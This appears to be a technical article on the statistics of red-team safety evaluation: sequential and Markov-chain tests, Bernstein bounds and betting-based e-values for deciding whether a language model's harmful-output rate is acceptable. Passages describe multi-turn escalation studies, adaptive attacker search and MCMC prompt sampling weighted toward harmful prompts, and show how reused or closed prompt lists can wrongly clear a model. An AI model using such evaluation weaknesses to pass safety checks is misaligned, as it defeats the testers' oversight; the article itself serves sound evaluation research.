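Independent trials (γ = 1) are the best case for comparing these tests with Wald's. With ε at 5%, the fixed-length test then needs about 29,957 trials, while 530 are enough for a test that uses exact binomial probabilities.

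With the spacing ξ = 0.3 used in the biochemical study, M is about 139.7 for the sequential test. Even with no harmful outputs, the test can't clear the model until the number of harmful outputs expected at the threshold rate reaches M, which takes 6,983 trials. The first scheduled check after that is at trial 7,268. Wald's test clears the same run after 145 trials because its equivalent of M is only 2.6 harmful outputs.

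The next table compares the tests. The averages for the sequential Markov chain tests use the normal approximation with independent trials.

| Test, at γ = 1 | Clears a run without harmful outputs at trial | Average trials at a harm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 29,957 | 29,957 |
| Sequential, with indifference region | 7,268 | about 16,000 |
| Sequential, without indifference region | 32,118 | about 119,000 |
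| Wald's test | 145 | 287 |

The sequential test therefore roughly halves the fixed length, as Wald's test does for its own fixed-sample counterpart. But Gyori and Paulin's proved bound on the expected length doesn't show this. Their proposition states it as

(1 + ξ) × (M/Δ + 2√((M + 2Δ)/(γΔ³) + 2/(γΔ²))).

With Δ = 0.01, this bound is about 48,900 trials, compared with 29,957 for the fixed-length test. The proposition has the term 2/(γΔ²) inside the square root, but the last line of its proof has the term outside, which raises the bound to about 74,900. Rabinovich and colleagues restate the bound with the term inside. The proof's version follows naturally from its final step, an upper bound on an integral. Evaluating that integral numerically gives just under 40,000 trials, so both versions are valid upper bounds in this example, but neither guarantees a saving over the fixed-length test.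 At an error limit of 0.1%, the proposition's version is slightly below the fixed length even for a model at the edge of the indifference region, if the evaluator uses the spacing that Gyori and Paulin recommend.

The actual error rates are practically zero. For a model at 1%, a false alarm would require a count at least 24 standard deviations above its expected value, and for a model at 3%, a false clearance would require a count about 14 standard deviations below. Most of the gap between the proven bound and these rates comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and little comes from the union bound. The simplifications in the proof account for a factor of just over two, since adding up the Hoeffding bounds for all the checks gives 2.1%.

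The function-specific test does worse on independent trials because of its constants. With T equal to 1, its boundary is 16 times as far away, and it needs about 112,000 trials to pass a model that produces no harmful outputs.

### Using the small variance of rare harm

A score that is 1 only 3% of the time has a variance of 0.029, and a bound that uses this fact can be much tighter. The usual choice is *Bernstein's inequality*. Jiang, Sun and Fan (2018), in *Bernstein's inequality for general Markov chains*, prove a version for stationary chains, whether or not they are reversible. Let λ be 1 − γ, or 0 if that is negative, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. If a score never differs from its mean by more than c, the probability that the average of n scores exceeds its mean by more than δ is at most

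exp(−nδ²/(2(A₁σ² + A₂cδ))).

A₁ is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), the factor by which the variance of a long-run average increases when each step of the chain either repeats the previous state or draws a new one. Jiang and colleagues point out that no valid bound can have a smaller factor, because the variance for this chain increases by exactly that much. A₂ is 1/3 when λ = 0 and 5/(1 − λ) otherwise.

A red team can use this inequality without estimating a variance, because a score of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p) when the harm rate is p. Falsely clearing a model whose harm rate is 3% is the harder error to limit. For that model, σ² is 0.0291 and c is 0.97, and at γ = 1 the fixed-length test needs about 1,940 trials instead of 29,957.

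Besides the Hoeffding inequality, León and Perron's paper gives a still better bound, a longer formula that depends on the harm rate as well as the gap. The table shows how many trials each bound requires for a fixed-length test with a cutoff of 2%.

| Spectral gap γ | Gyori and Paulin's Hoeffding form | León and Perron's Hoeffding form | Jiang and colleagues' Bernstein bound | León and Perron's longer formula |
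|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 1,940 | 1,540 |
| 0.5 | 59,900 | 44,900 | 11,000 | 4,370 |
| 0.1 | 300,000 | 285,000 | 62,200 | 27,500 |

The first two columns differ because Gyori and Paulin simplified the constant in León and Perron's inequality. The simplification barely increases the required number of trials when the gap is small, but doubles it when the trials are independent. The Bernstein bound requires about 4,700 trials at γ = 0.99, more than twice as many as at γ = 1, although the trials are hardly more dependent. This happens because A₂ rises from 1/3 to 5 as soon as λ is positive.

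Bernstein's inequality can also replace Hoeffding's in the sequential test. At γ = 1, a boundary of M = 8.6 is enough, because the bounds on false clearance at the separate checks add up to less than 4%, and those on false alarm to less than 0.1%. The test can then clear a run without harmful outputs at trial 532, and it takes roughly 1,000 trials on average for a model with a 1% harmful-output rate. Most of the extra trials in the original test were therefore due to ignoring the variance, and a smaller part to the union bound and the spaced checks.

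These bounds still assume that the chain starts in its stationary distribution. *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry* (2026) restates Jiang and colleagues' inequality together with a version for other starting distributions, which would suit a run that begins every conversation in the same way. Red-team runs may not behave like such chains, however.

### What any test must pay for unknown correlation

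In *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the expected length of any valid test on a chain with finitely many states. The tests they consider can reach only one verdict, which in this setting would be to clear the model. A valid test must eventually clear every acceptable chain, and its probability of ever clearing an unacceptable one must be at most α.

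The expected number of trials is then at least ln(1/α)/D, minus a correction. D is the average evidence per trial against the unacceptable chain that is hardest to rule out. This average weights the evidence from a trial after each possible state by how often the true chain visits that state.

For a model with a harm rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring trials, an evaluator who knows the correlation only has to rule out chains with the same correlation and a harm rate of 3% or more. D is then about 0.0045, and the minimum is about 660 trials. Wald's test with the correct four-step score needs slightly fewer, 590, because it may end some runs with a false alarm.

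If the evaluator doesn't know the correlation, more chains could explain the results. The hardest to rule out has a harm rate of 3% and a correlation of about 0.73. Its streaks of harmful outputs last nearly four trials on average instead of two, so they start less often than in a 3% chain with shorter streaks, and a run with few harmful outputs is less surprising. D falls to 0.0019, and the minimum rises to about 1,560 trials. Assuming a spectral gap of at least 0.5 rules this chain out and brings the minimum back to 660, about 900 fewer trials.

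Sethi and colleagues also construct a test that does not require the tester to know the gap, and whose expected length approaches the minimum as α shrinks towards zero. The result does not show how close the test comes to the minimum when α is 5%, but it suggests that tests based on the likelihood of the whole chain could need several times fewer trials than the 4,370 in the table.

### Tests of whether one state is typical

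Some other tests with "Markov chain" in their names instead check whether a single given state could be a random draw from a chain's stationary distribution. Besag and Clifford introduced two such tests in 1989. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas, 2026) describes the parallel one. The tester runs the chain backwards from the given state for a number of steps, then runs many separate chains forwards from the state it reaches, each for the same number of steps. If the given state is a random draw, it and the end points are interchangeable. A given state that scores higher than all of 99 end points is therefore significant at 1%.

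Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (*Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, 2016) test a given state with a single walk that starts from it. If the state's score is among the lowest fraction ε of all scores on the walk, the result is significant at √(2ε). For an ε of one in a million, this significance level is about 0.0014. They applied the test to Pennsylvania's congressional districts, using a chain that makes small random changes to the map. The actual map was an outlier, with p-values between 0.00025 and 0.0000008.

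This outlier test requires reversibility but no spectral gap, so it works even for a chain whose distribution always depends on its starting point. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) note in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* that Besag and Clifford's serial test, which runs the chain in two directions from the given state, improves the significance from √(2ε) to ε.

A red team can't escape the need for a gap in the same way, because it observes the chain itself and wants to know the chain's long-run average. In the districting problem, the map is the only observation, and the chain is a tool that the tester can run at will under known rules. A test of typicality also doesn't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable harm rates, or define an indifference region between them, since a state can be typical of a chain whose harm rate is 3%.

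Dombowsky and colleagues extend Besag and Clifford's method to sequential experiments, where the given state can be a whole data set. The extended method could in principle test whether a run of red-team results came from one fully specified distribution, or from one of a finite list. But the hypothesis that a model's harm rate is at most 1% is much broader, since it allows infinitely many patterns of dependence between the trials.

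## Whether evaluation runs behave like mixing Markov chains

Gyori and Paulin's tests keep their error limits if a run meets four conditions: the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, the long-run average of the scores is the harm rate the evaluator wants to test, the chain is reversible, and the evaluator knows a positive lower bound on its spectral gap γ. A red team can design a run that meets all four, but ordinary conversations may meet none of them.

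### Runs that reuse prompts

Suppose that before each trial the evaluator keeps the current prompt with probability 1 − s and otherwise draws a new one from the source of prompts. A prompt then lasts for 1/s trials on average. Let q be the current prompt's probability of eliciting harm and p the average over the source. The next output is harmful with probability

(1 − s)q + sp.

This differs from p by (1 − s)(q − p), so one step multiplies the current prompt's deviation from the average by 1 − s. The same holds for any other property of a prompt, such as its length. The second largest eigenvalue is therefore 1 − s, and the spectral gap is s.

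This run meets all four conditions. Its long-run average is the harm rate over the source, and it moves from one prompt to another as often as it moves back. The evaluator also knows the gap without estimating it, because the evaluator chose s.

The error bound of the fixed-length test depends on the number of trials n only through the product γn. With m outputs per prompt on average, γ is 1/m, so γn is n/m, roughly the number of prompts. In the running example, with ten outputs per prompt, the test needs about 300,000 outputs from 30,000 prompts. One output from each of 30,000 prompts would give the same guarantee.

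The bound is this strict because the gap doesn't depend on how closely a prompt's outputs agree. If ρ is the intracluster correlation, outputs k trials apart have correlation ρ(1 − s)^k, and the variance of a long-run average is 1 + 2ρ(1 − s)/s times its value for independent trials. At s = 0.1, this factor is 19 if a prompt's outputs always agree and 5.5 if ρ is 0.25, but the gap is 0.1 in both cases. Rabinovich and colleagues define a function-specific gap, which ignores slow-changing properties unrelated to the score. This gap doesn't help here because it also equals s unless all prompts have the same harm rate.

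With a single fixed prompt, s and the gap are both 0, and the required number of trials is infinite. This is correct, because more outputs from one prompt measure only that prompt's rate.

A closed list of prompts is more misleading because the tests appear to work. If the evaluator picks a prompt at random from the same 100 for every trial, the trials are independent draws from the list and the gap is 1. But the long-run average is the harm rate on that list. Suppose each prompt always gives the same verdict and 3% of prompts in the wider population produce harmful outputs. About 19% of random lists of 100 then contain at most one such prompt. The model's rate on those lists is 1% or lower, so a test with unlimited outputs would clear the model.

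### Conversations

Suppose a conversation is a two-state chain in which harm starts with probability 1% after a harmless turn and ends with probability 20% after a harmful one. In the long run harm must start as often as it ends, so the share of harmful turns is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 4.8%. The second eigenvalue is 1 − 0.01 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the spectral gap is 0.21.

Gyori and Paulin's burn-in of 30/γ steps comes to 143 turns here. They also call for more than 100/γ steps, or 476 turns, to estimate the gap. Few red-team conversations are that long. The burn-in rule is conservative, since in this chain the probability of harm is within 0.1 percentage points of its long-run value after 30 turns, whatever the starting state. But even a 30-turn burn-in would use up most conversations.

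The early turns can't simply be ignored, because they are most of what users see. If the first turn is harmful with probability 1%, the probability at turn t is 4.8% × (1 − 0.79^t):

| Turns in the conversation | Harm rate at the last turn | Average harm rate per turn | Chance of at least one harmful turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 9.6% |
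| 20 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 4.4% | 39.5% |

This model's harmful-output rate is acceptable on the first turn, inside the indifference region over five turns and unacceptable over ten, by the limits of the running example. None of these rates is the long-run rate that the Markov chain tests address, so an evaluator has to decide which rate matters before choosing a test.

A run of many conversations can have a meaningful long-run rate. Suppose each conversation in the example has a 10% chance of ending after every turn, and a new one then begins. The probability that a harmful turn is followed by another is now 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 72.1%. The long-run rate is about 3.5% and the gap is 0.289, so the recommended burn-in is 104 turns, or about ten conversations. The rate would be 4.0% if conversations averaged 20 turns instead of ten, so conversation lengths in the test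 should match those in actual use.

Once a model has given dangerous instructions, it can't take them back, so an evaluator may count every later turn as harmful. The long-run rate of harmful turns is then 100% for any model that can fail at all, whether harm starts once in a hundred turns or once in a million. A test of that rate would correctly put every such model above the threshold and couldn't distinguish between them.

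The sensible quantity here is the probability that the model stays safe for a stated number of turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define it for the worst-case attacker who sees the conversation's state before writing each message. If every turn is safe with probability at least p, then k turns are all safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten turns is only about 60%.

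Liu and colleagues also propose a bound β^k for conversations that tend to stay at a distance from unsafe states. But β is the probability of both staying safe and keeping that distance, so it can't exceed the probability of staying safe. The bound can therefore improve on p^k only if the evaluator's value for p is too low. Their experiments certify safety only against changes of up to five characters in given messages, which leaves out most real multi-turn attacks.

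### What multi-turn measurements show

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, fitted a two-state Markov chain to correct and incorrect answers. They asked GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash multiple-choice questions at temperature zero, then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine more turns. For 80% of the questions, they counted how often answers changed, and they used those frequencies to predict accuracy on the rest.

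The predictions were fairly good. With "Think again" as the follow-up on a set of maths problems, predicted and observed accuracy at turn ten differed by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini. The fitted long-run accuracy was 4 to 10 points below first-turn accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and 9 to 16 points below for Gemini, depending on the follow-up.

The largest of these drops relies heavily on extrapolation. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini started at 41.4% accuracy and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but the fitted chain puts its long-run accuracy at 25.8%. If accuracy fell steadily to its lowest value at turn ten, the spectral gap would be about 0.04, and accuracy would take roughly 64 turns to come within one point of the long-run value, far more than the ten observed. The study also has no error bars, uses models from 2024 and 2025, and measures wrong answers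 rather than harmful outputs.

A good fit to average accuracy doesn't establish the Markov property either. Suppose that in half of all conversations each turn is harmful with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and in the other half no turn is ever harmful. The harm rate is then 25% at every turn. The probability of harm is 1/2 after a harmful turn and 1/6 after a harmless one. A Markov chain with these probabilities matches the 25% rate at every turn and has a gap of 0.67. But a conversation never switches from one kind to the other, so the true gap is 0, and turns a hundred apart are as strongly correlated as adjacent turns. An evaluator who used the fitted gap would badly overstate the evidence from one long conversation.

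A better check is whether earlier turns help to predict the next one once the current turn is known. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, publish counts that allow this. They put 500 three-turn medical scenarios to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In each scenario, the user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice, then asks two follow-up questions. An automated judge classified each response as safe, unsafe or a partial leak. This table leaves out conversations with a partial leak in the first two turns:

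| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Conversations | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1,092 | 12.0% |
| unsafe | safe | 81 | 14.8% |
| safe | unsafe | 1,565 | 66.3% |
| unsafe | unsafe | 936 | 87.5% |

In a two-state Markov chain, the last two rows would agree apart from chance, but they differ by 21 points. Differences between models don't fully explain this gap, because it appears within each of the eight models, ranging from 10 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

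The transition probabilities also change during the conversation. After a safe first turn, the second was unsafe 53.7% of the time, but after a safe second turn, the third was unsafe only 12.1% of the time. If partial leaks count as safe, a chain fitted to the first two turns predicts that 76% of third turns will be unsafe, but the observed share was 53%.

Several things could cause these failures. Some scenarios are probably harder than others for every model, which would create exchangeable correlation like that in the coin-toss example. Errors by the judge could add apparent memory, because the first label would then give information about whether the second is right, although the judge agreed with two physicians on 94.3% of responses. The follow-up questions also differed. After a safe first turn, 79.9% of responses were unsafe when the user asked what other people take, but only 21.5%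 when the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. The transition probabilities therefore depend on both the model and the user's messages.

No standard correction converts first-turn results into multi-turn results. In the medical scenarios, the unsafe rate rose from 26.4% to 63.0% and then fell to 53.1%. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals after one exchange with refusals at the end of longer agent runs on harmful tasks. The refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the multi-turn rate was higher for four models and lower for the other four. The evaluations used different prompt formats and tools, which may explain some of the difference.

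### Attackers that learn and chains that run one way

An attacker who changes strategy also changes the transition probabilities. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes adaptive search, in which an attacker uses the model's earlier responses or scores to propose new prompts. The paper measures the highest probability of harm for any prompt found within a given budget. This maximum can't fall as the budget grows, so it isn't the kind of long-run average that the Markov chain tests require.

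Including the attacker's memory in the state could restore a fixed law, but the resulting chain may have a gap of 0. Suppose that on each trial an attacker chooses at random between a strategy that succeeds 1% of the time and one that succeeds 5% of the time, until one succeeds, and then keeps using that one. Five runs in six settle at a harm rate of 5% and the sixth settles at 1%. The averages of the two kinds of run stay different however much data is collected, even though both test the same model.

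*Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* includes a bound for chains whose transition probabilities change over time. It shows that the observed rate is close to its expected value if the chain mixes quickly. If the attacker learns during the run, the harm rate changes, and the expected value is its average over the run. For example, if the attacker's success rate rises steadily from 1% to 5%, the average is 3%, but a longer or shorter run would give a different average. The test's verdict would therefore apply only to that attacker with that number of attempts.

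Reversibility can fail even when the transition probabilities are fixed. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) gives a three-state example that could describe an attack. The attacker always moves from an opening to a build-up and then to a harmful request. After the request, the attacker is equally likely to repeat it or start again. The chain never goes directly from the request back to the build-up, so it is not reversible.

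For such chains, the pseudo-spectral gap replaces γ. Running the time-reversed chain for k steps and then the original chain for k steps gives a combined move that is always reversible, so it has an ordinary spectral gap. The pseudo-spectral gap is the largest value of that gap divided by k, over all k. In the example, k = 1 gives 0, because one step back from the build-up always leads to the opening and one step forward always returns to the build-up. With k = 2, the combined move has a gap of 0.59, which gives about 0.29, the largest value for any k.

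Non-reversibility alone is therefore manageable. For equal gaps, the Bernstein bounds in the same paper on concentration inequalities require about twice as many trials for a non-reversible chain as for a reversible one.

The common design of exactly ten outputs per prompt causes more trouble than the random refreshing described earlier. The chain's state must include how many outputs the current prompt has produced, and this count cycles from one to ten forever. The count always stays predictable, so even the pseudo-spectral gap is 0. The run is still easy to analyse if the evaluator counts each whole prompt as one trial, because the totals for different prompts are independent.

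### Estimating the gap from one run

An evaluator who doesn't control the gap has to estimate it. In the conversation example, the recommended 476 turns contain about 23 harmful ones, and only four or five of those are followed by a harmless turn. Even if the evaluator knows that the chain has two states and counts the transitions, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.08, when the true gap is 0.21. An estimate one standard error too high would raise the fixed-length test's guaranteed error limit from 5% to about 12%.

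A run without harmful outputs contains no information about how likely a harmless output is to follow a harmful one, so it barely constrains the spectral gap. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) shows that every estimator has a limit of this kind. If harm may be as rare as 1%, then for any estimator of the gap that uses 25 or fewer trials, there is a two-state chain on which it is off by at least 0.125 with probability at least 3/8.

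More states make estimation harder. Hsu and colleagues show that some chains with d states require a number of observations proportional to d × ln(d)/γ, because the run may have to visit every state repeatedly. If the state of a conversation is its whole transcript, the number of possible states is enormous. The transcript also grows with every turn, so the conversation never returns to an earlier state and has no stationary distribution. An evaluator therefore has to summarise the transcript in a few states and assume that the summary captures everything that affects later harm.

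Scores alone can make a chain that mixes slowly seem to mix quickly. In the run that changes its prompt with probability 0.1, neighbouring scores have a correlation of only 0.225 if ρ is 0.25. Gyori and Paulin's procedure starts from this correlation, which gives an estimated gap of 0.775 instead of 0.1. The procedure can go on to use more distant trials, depending on the first estimate, but with 1,000 trials and only the scores it would stop at 0.775. Gyori and Paulin tell users to track quantities that together identify the chain's state. In their biochemical study these were the four reaction rates, but a conversation has no comparable set of quantities.

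For non-reversible chains, Wolfer and Kontorovich give a method whose required run length grows with the inverse cube of the pseudo-spectral gap. In the corresponding result for reversible chains, the required length grows only with the inverse of the gap. Wolfer and Kontorovich leave open whether the cube is necessary. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (2022) reports that its method saves a factor of the number of states in the worst case, compared with directly estimating the mixing time.

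Both Hsu et al. and Wolfer and Kontorovich also construct confidence intervals for the gap from the observed run alone. An evaluator could use the lower end of such an interval as the gap in the test and split the error limit, for example 1% for the interval and 4% for the test. The total error is then at most 5% if the states form a Markov chain. When the interval is wide, its lower end may be so close to 0 that the test would take too long to be practical.

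A red team can save a transcript and continue it many times from the same point, which the single-run methods don't do. Both papers note that restarting a chain from chosen states makes estimation much easier. In the conversation example, 100 continuations from harmful turns would estimate the 20% chance that the next turn is harmless with a standard error of 4 percentage points. A single run would need about 2,100 turns to include 100 harmful ones. The saved transcripts should be varied, because real conversations that have just turned harmful may differ in how easily they return to harmless output.

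### Prompts from an MCMC sampler

A red team that generates its prompts by MCMC matches Gyori and Paulin's setting most closely. Each step proposes changing a few words of the current prompt. The red team chooses the distribution to sample from, which could be the prompts' probability under a language model. The target model answers each prompt, and a judge scores the answer 0 or 1. This has the same structure as the biochemical study, with prompts in place of reaction rates. The standard acceptance rule makes the chain reversible, and the long-run average score is the harm rate over the chosen distribution.

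The spectral gap is the only remaining unknown. The evaluator can at least track properties of the prompt, such as topic and length, and compare chains from different starting points. If small changes to the prompt rarely lead from one topic to another, the gap will be tiny, and a chain that stays on one topic may look as if it has settled. A red team that can draw prompts independently from the same distribution should do so, because this avoids the problem.

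MCMC is more attractive when the red team wants to concentrate on harmful prompts and still infer the original harm rate. Suppose the sampler treats each prompt and answer as one state and gives harmful states ten times their normal weight. A harm rate of p in the original distribution then becomes 10p/(10p + 1 − p) in the run, so the acceptable rate rises from 1% to 9.2% and the unacceptable rate from 3% to 23.6%. The distance δ grows from 1 to 7.2 percentage points, which shortens the fixed-length test from about 30,000/γ to about 570/γ. Much of this gain could disappear if the chain gets stuck among similar harmful prompts and its gap shrinks. The weight also has to stay fixed, because a sampler that adjusts it in response to its successes is another learning attacker.

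## Tests on the conditional harm rate

Gyori and Paulin's tests need a lower bound on how quickly the influence of past trials fades, and an evaluator of ordinary conversations rarely has one. Tests on the *conditional harm rate*, the probability that the next trial is harmful given everything seen so far, need neither that bound nor a model of the dependence. One of them is Wald's test described differently. But when trials share a prompt, the conditional harm rate can differ greatly from the harm rate over the source of prompts.

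### A bet against the acceptable rate

Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before every trial that the output will be harmful. The gambler wants to discredit the hypothesis that the conditional harm rate never exceeds p0. After a trial with result X, which is 1 if harmful and 0 if not, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − p0).

The *stake* λ may depend on everything that happened before the trial, but not on the trial itself. It must lie between 0 and 1/p0 so that the gambler's money never becomes negative. If the conditional harm rate on that trial is q, the multiplier averages 1 + λ(q − p0), which is at most 1 whenever q is at most p0. No bet therefore has a positive expected gain while the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

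The gambler's money is a *test supermartingale*, a running evidence score that starts at 1 and is not expected to rise while the tested hypothesis is true. Its value at a single moment is an *e-value*, which *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) defines as any nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however long the run. The proof is short:

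1. Let the gambler stop betting as soon as the score reaches 1/α, by setting every later stake to 0. The score then stays where it is.
2. No bet raises the expected score, so after any number n of trials it is still at most 1.
3. In runs that reached 1/α by trial n, the score is at least 1/α. In all other runs it is at least 0. The expected score is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of having reached 1/α.
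4. That product is at most 1, so the probability is at most α. This is true for every n, so a longer run cannot raise it above α.

With α at 5%, the evaluator can check the score after every trial and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. The proof does not assume that the trials are independent.

### Wald's factors as a stake

If the gambler always stakes λ = (p1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p0)), a harmful trial multiplies the score by 1 + λ(1 − p0) = p1/p0, and a harmless trial multiplies it by 1 − λp0 = (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). These are the factors in Wald's likelihood ratio. In the running example, the stake is about 2.02 and the factors are 3 and 0.9798. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved this identity and checked it in their software, where the gambler's score and the likelihood ratio agreed to the last digit for five pairs of rates.

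An evaluator who runs Wald's test is therefore already making this bet. If the alarm boundary is 1/α, which is 20 rather than Wald's 19, the false-alarm limit holds however the trials depend on each other, as long as the conditional harm rate never exceeds 1%.

To clear a model, the test reverses the bet. The hypothesis is that the conditional rate is always at least p1, and the multiplier is 1 + λ(p1 − X). With a stake of λ = (p1 − p0)/(p1(1 − p1)), about 0.687, a harmful trial multiplies the score by 1/3 and a harmless one by 1.0206, so this score is the reciprocal of the other. If a model produces no harmful outputs, the test clears it after 147 trials, two more than with Wald's boundary.

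In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a test of this kind to decide whether a changed AI agent stays below a harm target. They note that the test's limit on wrong approvals requires only that the conditional harm probability is at least the target when the agent is unsafe. But their guarantees on power (the probability of approving a safe agent) and average length assume independent episodes. By their formula, approving a model with a 1% harm rate against a 3% target takes at most 327 trials on average. If the trials are dependent, the test may take much longer or never finish.

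Polson and colleagues give the corresponding result for alarms. A likelihood-ratio score takes about ln(1/α)/μ trials to reach 1/α, plus a correction of order √ln(1/α), where μ is the average growth of the score's logarithm per trial. For a model with a 3% harm rate, the main term is 228 trials. The result requires conditions on the growth in each trial, and they show that it does not hold in general for evidence scores without the structure of a likelihood ratio.

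### What a badly chosen stake costs

Ville's inequality holds for every permitted stake, so a poor choice of stake cannot raise the error rate above its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this for a certificate that an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. They simulated 8,000 streams of 500 missions at a success rate of exactly 80%, so every certificate was an error (a false clearance, in red-team terms). For each of six stakes between 0.125 and 1.2375, at most 4.71% of streams ever received a certificate, against a limit of 5%. The simulated missions were independent, so the experiment confirms that the software works, but only the proof supports the claim that the limit holds for dependent missions.

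The choice of stake affects power, but the paper's figures on this are misleading. The average time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 missions at the highest stake to 403.9 at the lowest, which the paper calls a 28-fold difference in detection time. These times come from the same streams at 80%, so they show how soon the errors occurred, not how soon the test detects a true effect.

The order changes when the agent's true success rate is 90% and missions are independent. A stake of 0.625, which reproduces Wald's test of 80% against 90%, needs about 82 missions on average, while the lowest stake needs about 256. At the highest stake, one failure removes 99% of the score, and fewer than 30% of runs ever produce a certificate.

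An evaluator who doesn't know which stake to use can split the starting money among several and add up the results. The total is still a test supermartingale. With an equal split between two stakes, the total is always at least half of what the better stake would have produced alone. The test therefore stops no later than when the better stake alone would have reached 40, compared with 20 if the evaluator had used only that stake.

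### When the average is 1% and the conditional rate is not

The assumption about the conditional harm rate fails in the most common red-team design, which samples several outputs from each prompt. If 1% of prompts elicit harm and each prompt's outputs are either all harmful or all harmless, the overall harm rate is 1%, but after one harmful output, the next output from the same prompt is certain to be harmful. If the intracluster correlation is 0.25 and the overall rate is still 1%, that probability is about 26%, and the bet on the next output multiplies the score by 1.5 on average.

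The alarm is then correct about the hypothesis it tests, because the conditional harm rate exceeded 1%. But it would also be correct for a model with an average harm rate of 0.1% if that model repeats its rare failures. Evaluators usually want to know the average rate over the source of prompts, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

When each prompt produces ten identical outputs, a harmful prompt multiplies the score by 3^10, or 59,049, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.815, so the expected score after one prompt is 591 instead of 1. A test that can only raise alarms will raise one if any of the first 40 prompts is harmful, which happens in 33% of runs at a harm rate of 1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a similar problem with a stream that either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. Its average success rate is 50%, yet a test of whether the rate exceeds 50% issues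 a certificate in half of all runs instead of 5%.

For clearance, the condition fails after harmless outputs, and nearly all outputs are harmless. At a harm rate of 3% and an intracluster correlation of 0.25, the beta-binomial model gives a conditional harm rate of 2.25% after one harmless output from a prompt and 0.75% after nine. The clearance score therefore tends to rise during most prompts, even though the model is unacceptable.

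Putting the outputs in random order does not help, because with a fixed stake the final score depends only on the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. If each of 15 prompts has ten identical outputs, and only one prompt's outputs are harmful, the score after all 150 outputs is about 3,400 in any order.

The condition is sufficient for the error limit but not necessary. In the earlier library of 200 prompts with two harmful ones, the conditional rate doubles to 2% after 100 harmless prompts, but a false alarm is still impossible.

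The average and conditional rates are the same when the evaluator is interested in only one prompt. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tests whether a model's probability of giving an invalid answer to a particular question is at most 40%. The system samples up to 40 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and stops when an interval that is valid at every look lies entirely on one side of 40%. Because the question is fixed, differences between questions cause no correlation. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that answers are independent given the question, and Mohandas warns that deterministic decoding, very low temperatures or shared caches can violate this assumption.

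In the experiments, the system accepted all easy questions after 9.3 samples on average and rejected all hard ones after 6.1. These averages are too low for the published stopping rule, which cannot accept a question before sample 17 or reject one before sample 7. The rule would also need many samples to test for rare harm because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. With a 2% limit on the harm rate, it would need about 7,900 harmless outputs in a row.

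### One bet per cluster

If prompts are independent draws from the source, the evaluator can bet once per prompt instead of once per output. Let M be the share of a prompt's outputs that are harmful. The score is multiplied by

1 + λ(M − p0)

for an alarm, or by 1 + λ(p1 − M) for a clearance. Whatever the earlier prompts produced, the expected value of M for a new prompt is the harm rate of the source. The conditional rate and the average rate are now the same number, so both error limits hold for the claim the evaluator wants to make. The outputs within a prompt may depend on each other in any way. The same method works for conversations or templates if those are the independent draws.

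Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, proposes a protocol for testing whether vision-language models read price charts or merely extrapolate past trends. Each score compares a model's answers to a pair of charts, and scores from the same market episode may be dependent. Wang therefore recommends that an evaluator who wants to stop early bet on whole episodes or blocks, and states that randomising the order of the pairs is no substitute. The stake adapts to earlier results within fixed limits.

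The guarantee requires more outputs. The next table shows the average number of prompts needed to clear a model with a harm rate of 1%, using ten outputs per prompt and a clearance boundary of 20. In the middle row, 3.9% of prompts elicit harm about 26% of the time and the rest never do.

| Outputs from the same prompt | Stake of 0.687 | Stake of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| independent | about 225 prompts | about 155 prompts |
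| correlation of 0.25 | about 235 prompts | about 170 prompts |
| identical | about 325 prompts | no clearance in 27% of runs |

With one output per prompt and the smaller stake, the same clearance takes about 325 prompts, and so about 325 outputs. Using ten outputs per prompt reduces the number of prompts by up to half but raises the number of outputs to at least 1,550. If the evaluator knew that all outputs were independent, 325 outputs from 33 prompts would be enough. The ten-output test needs more because it allows for every kind of dependence between outputs from the same prompt.

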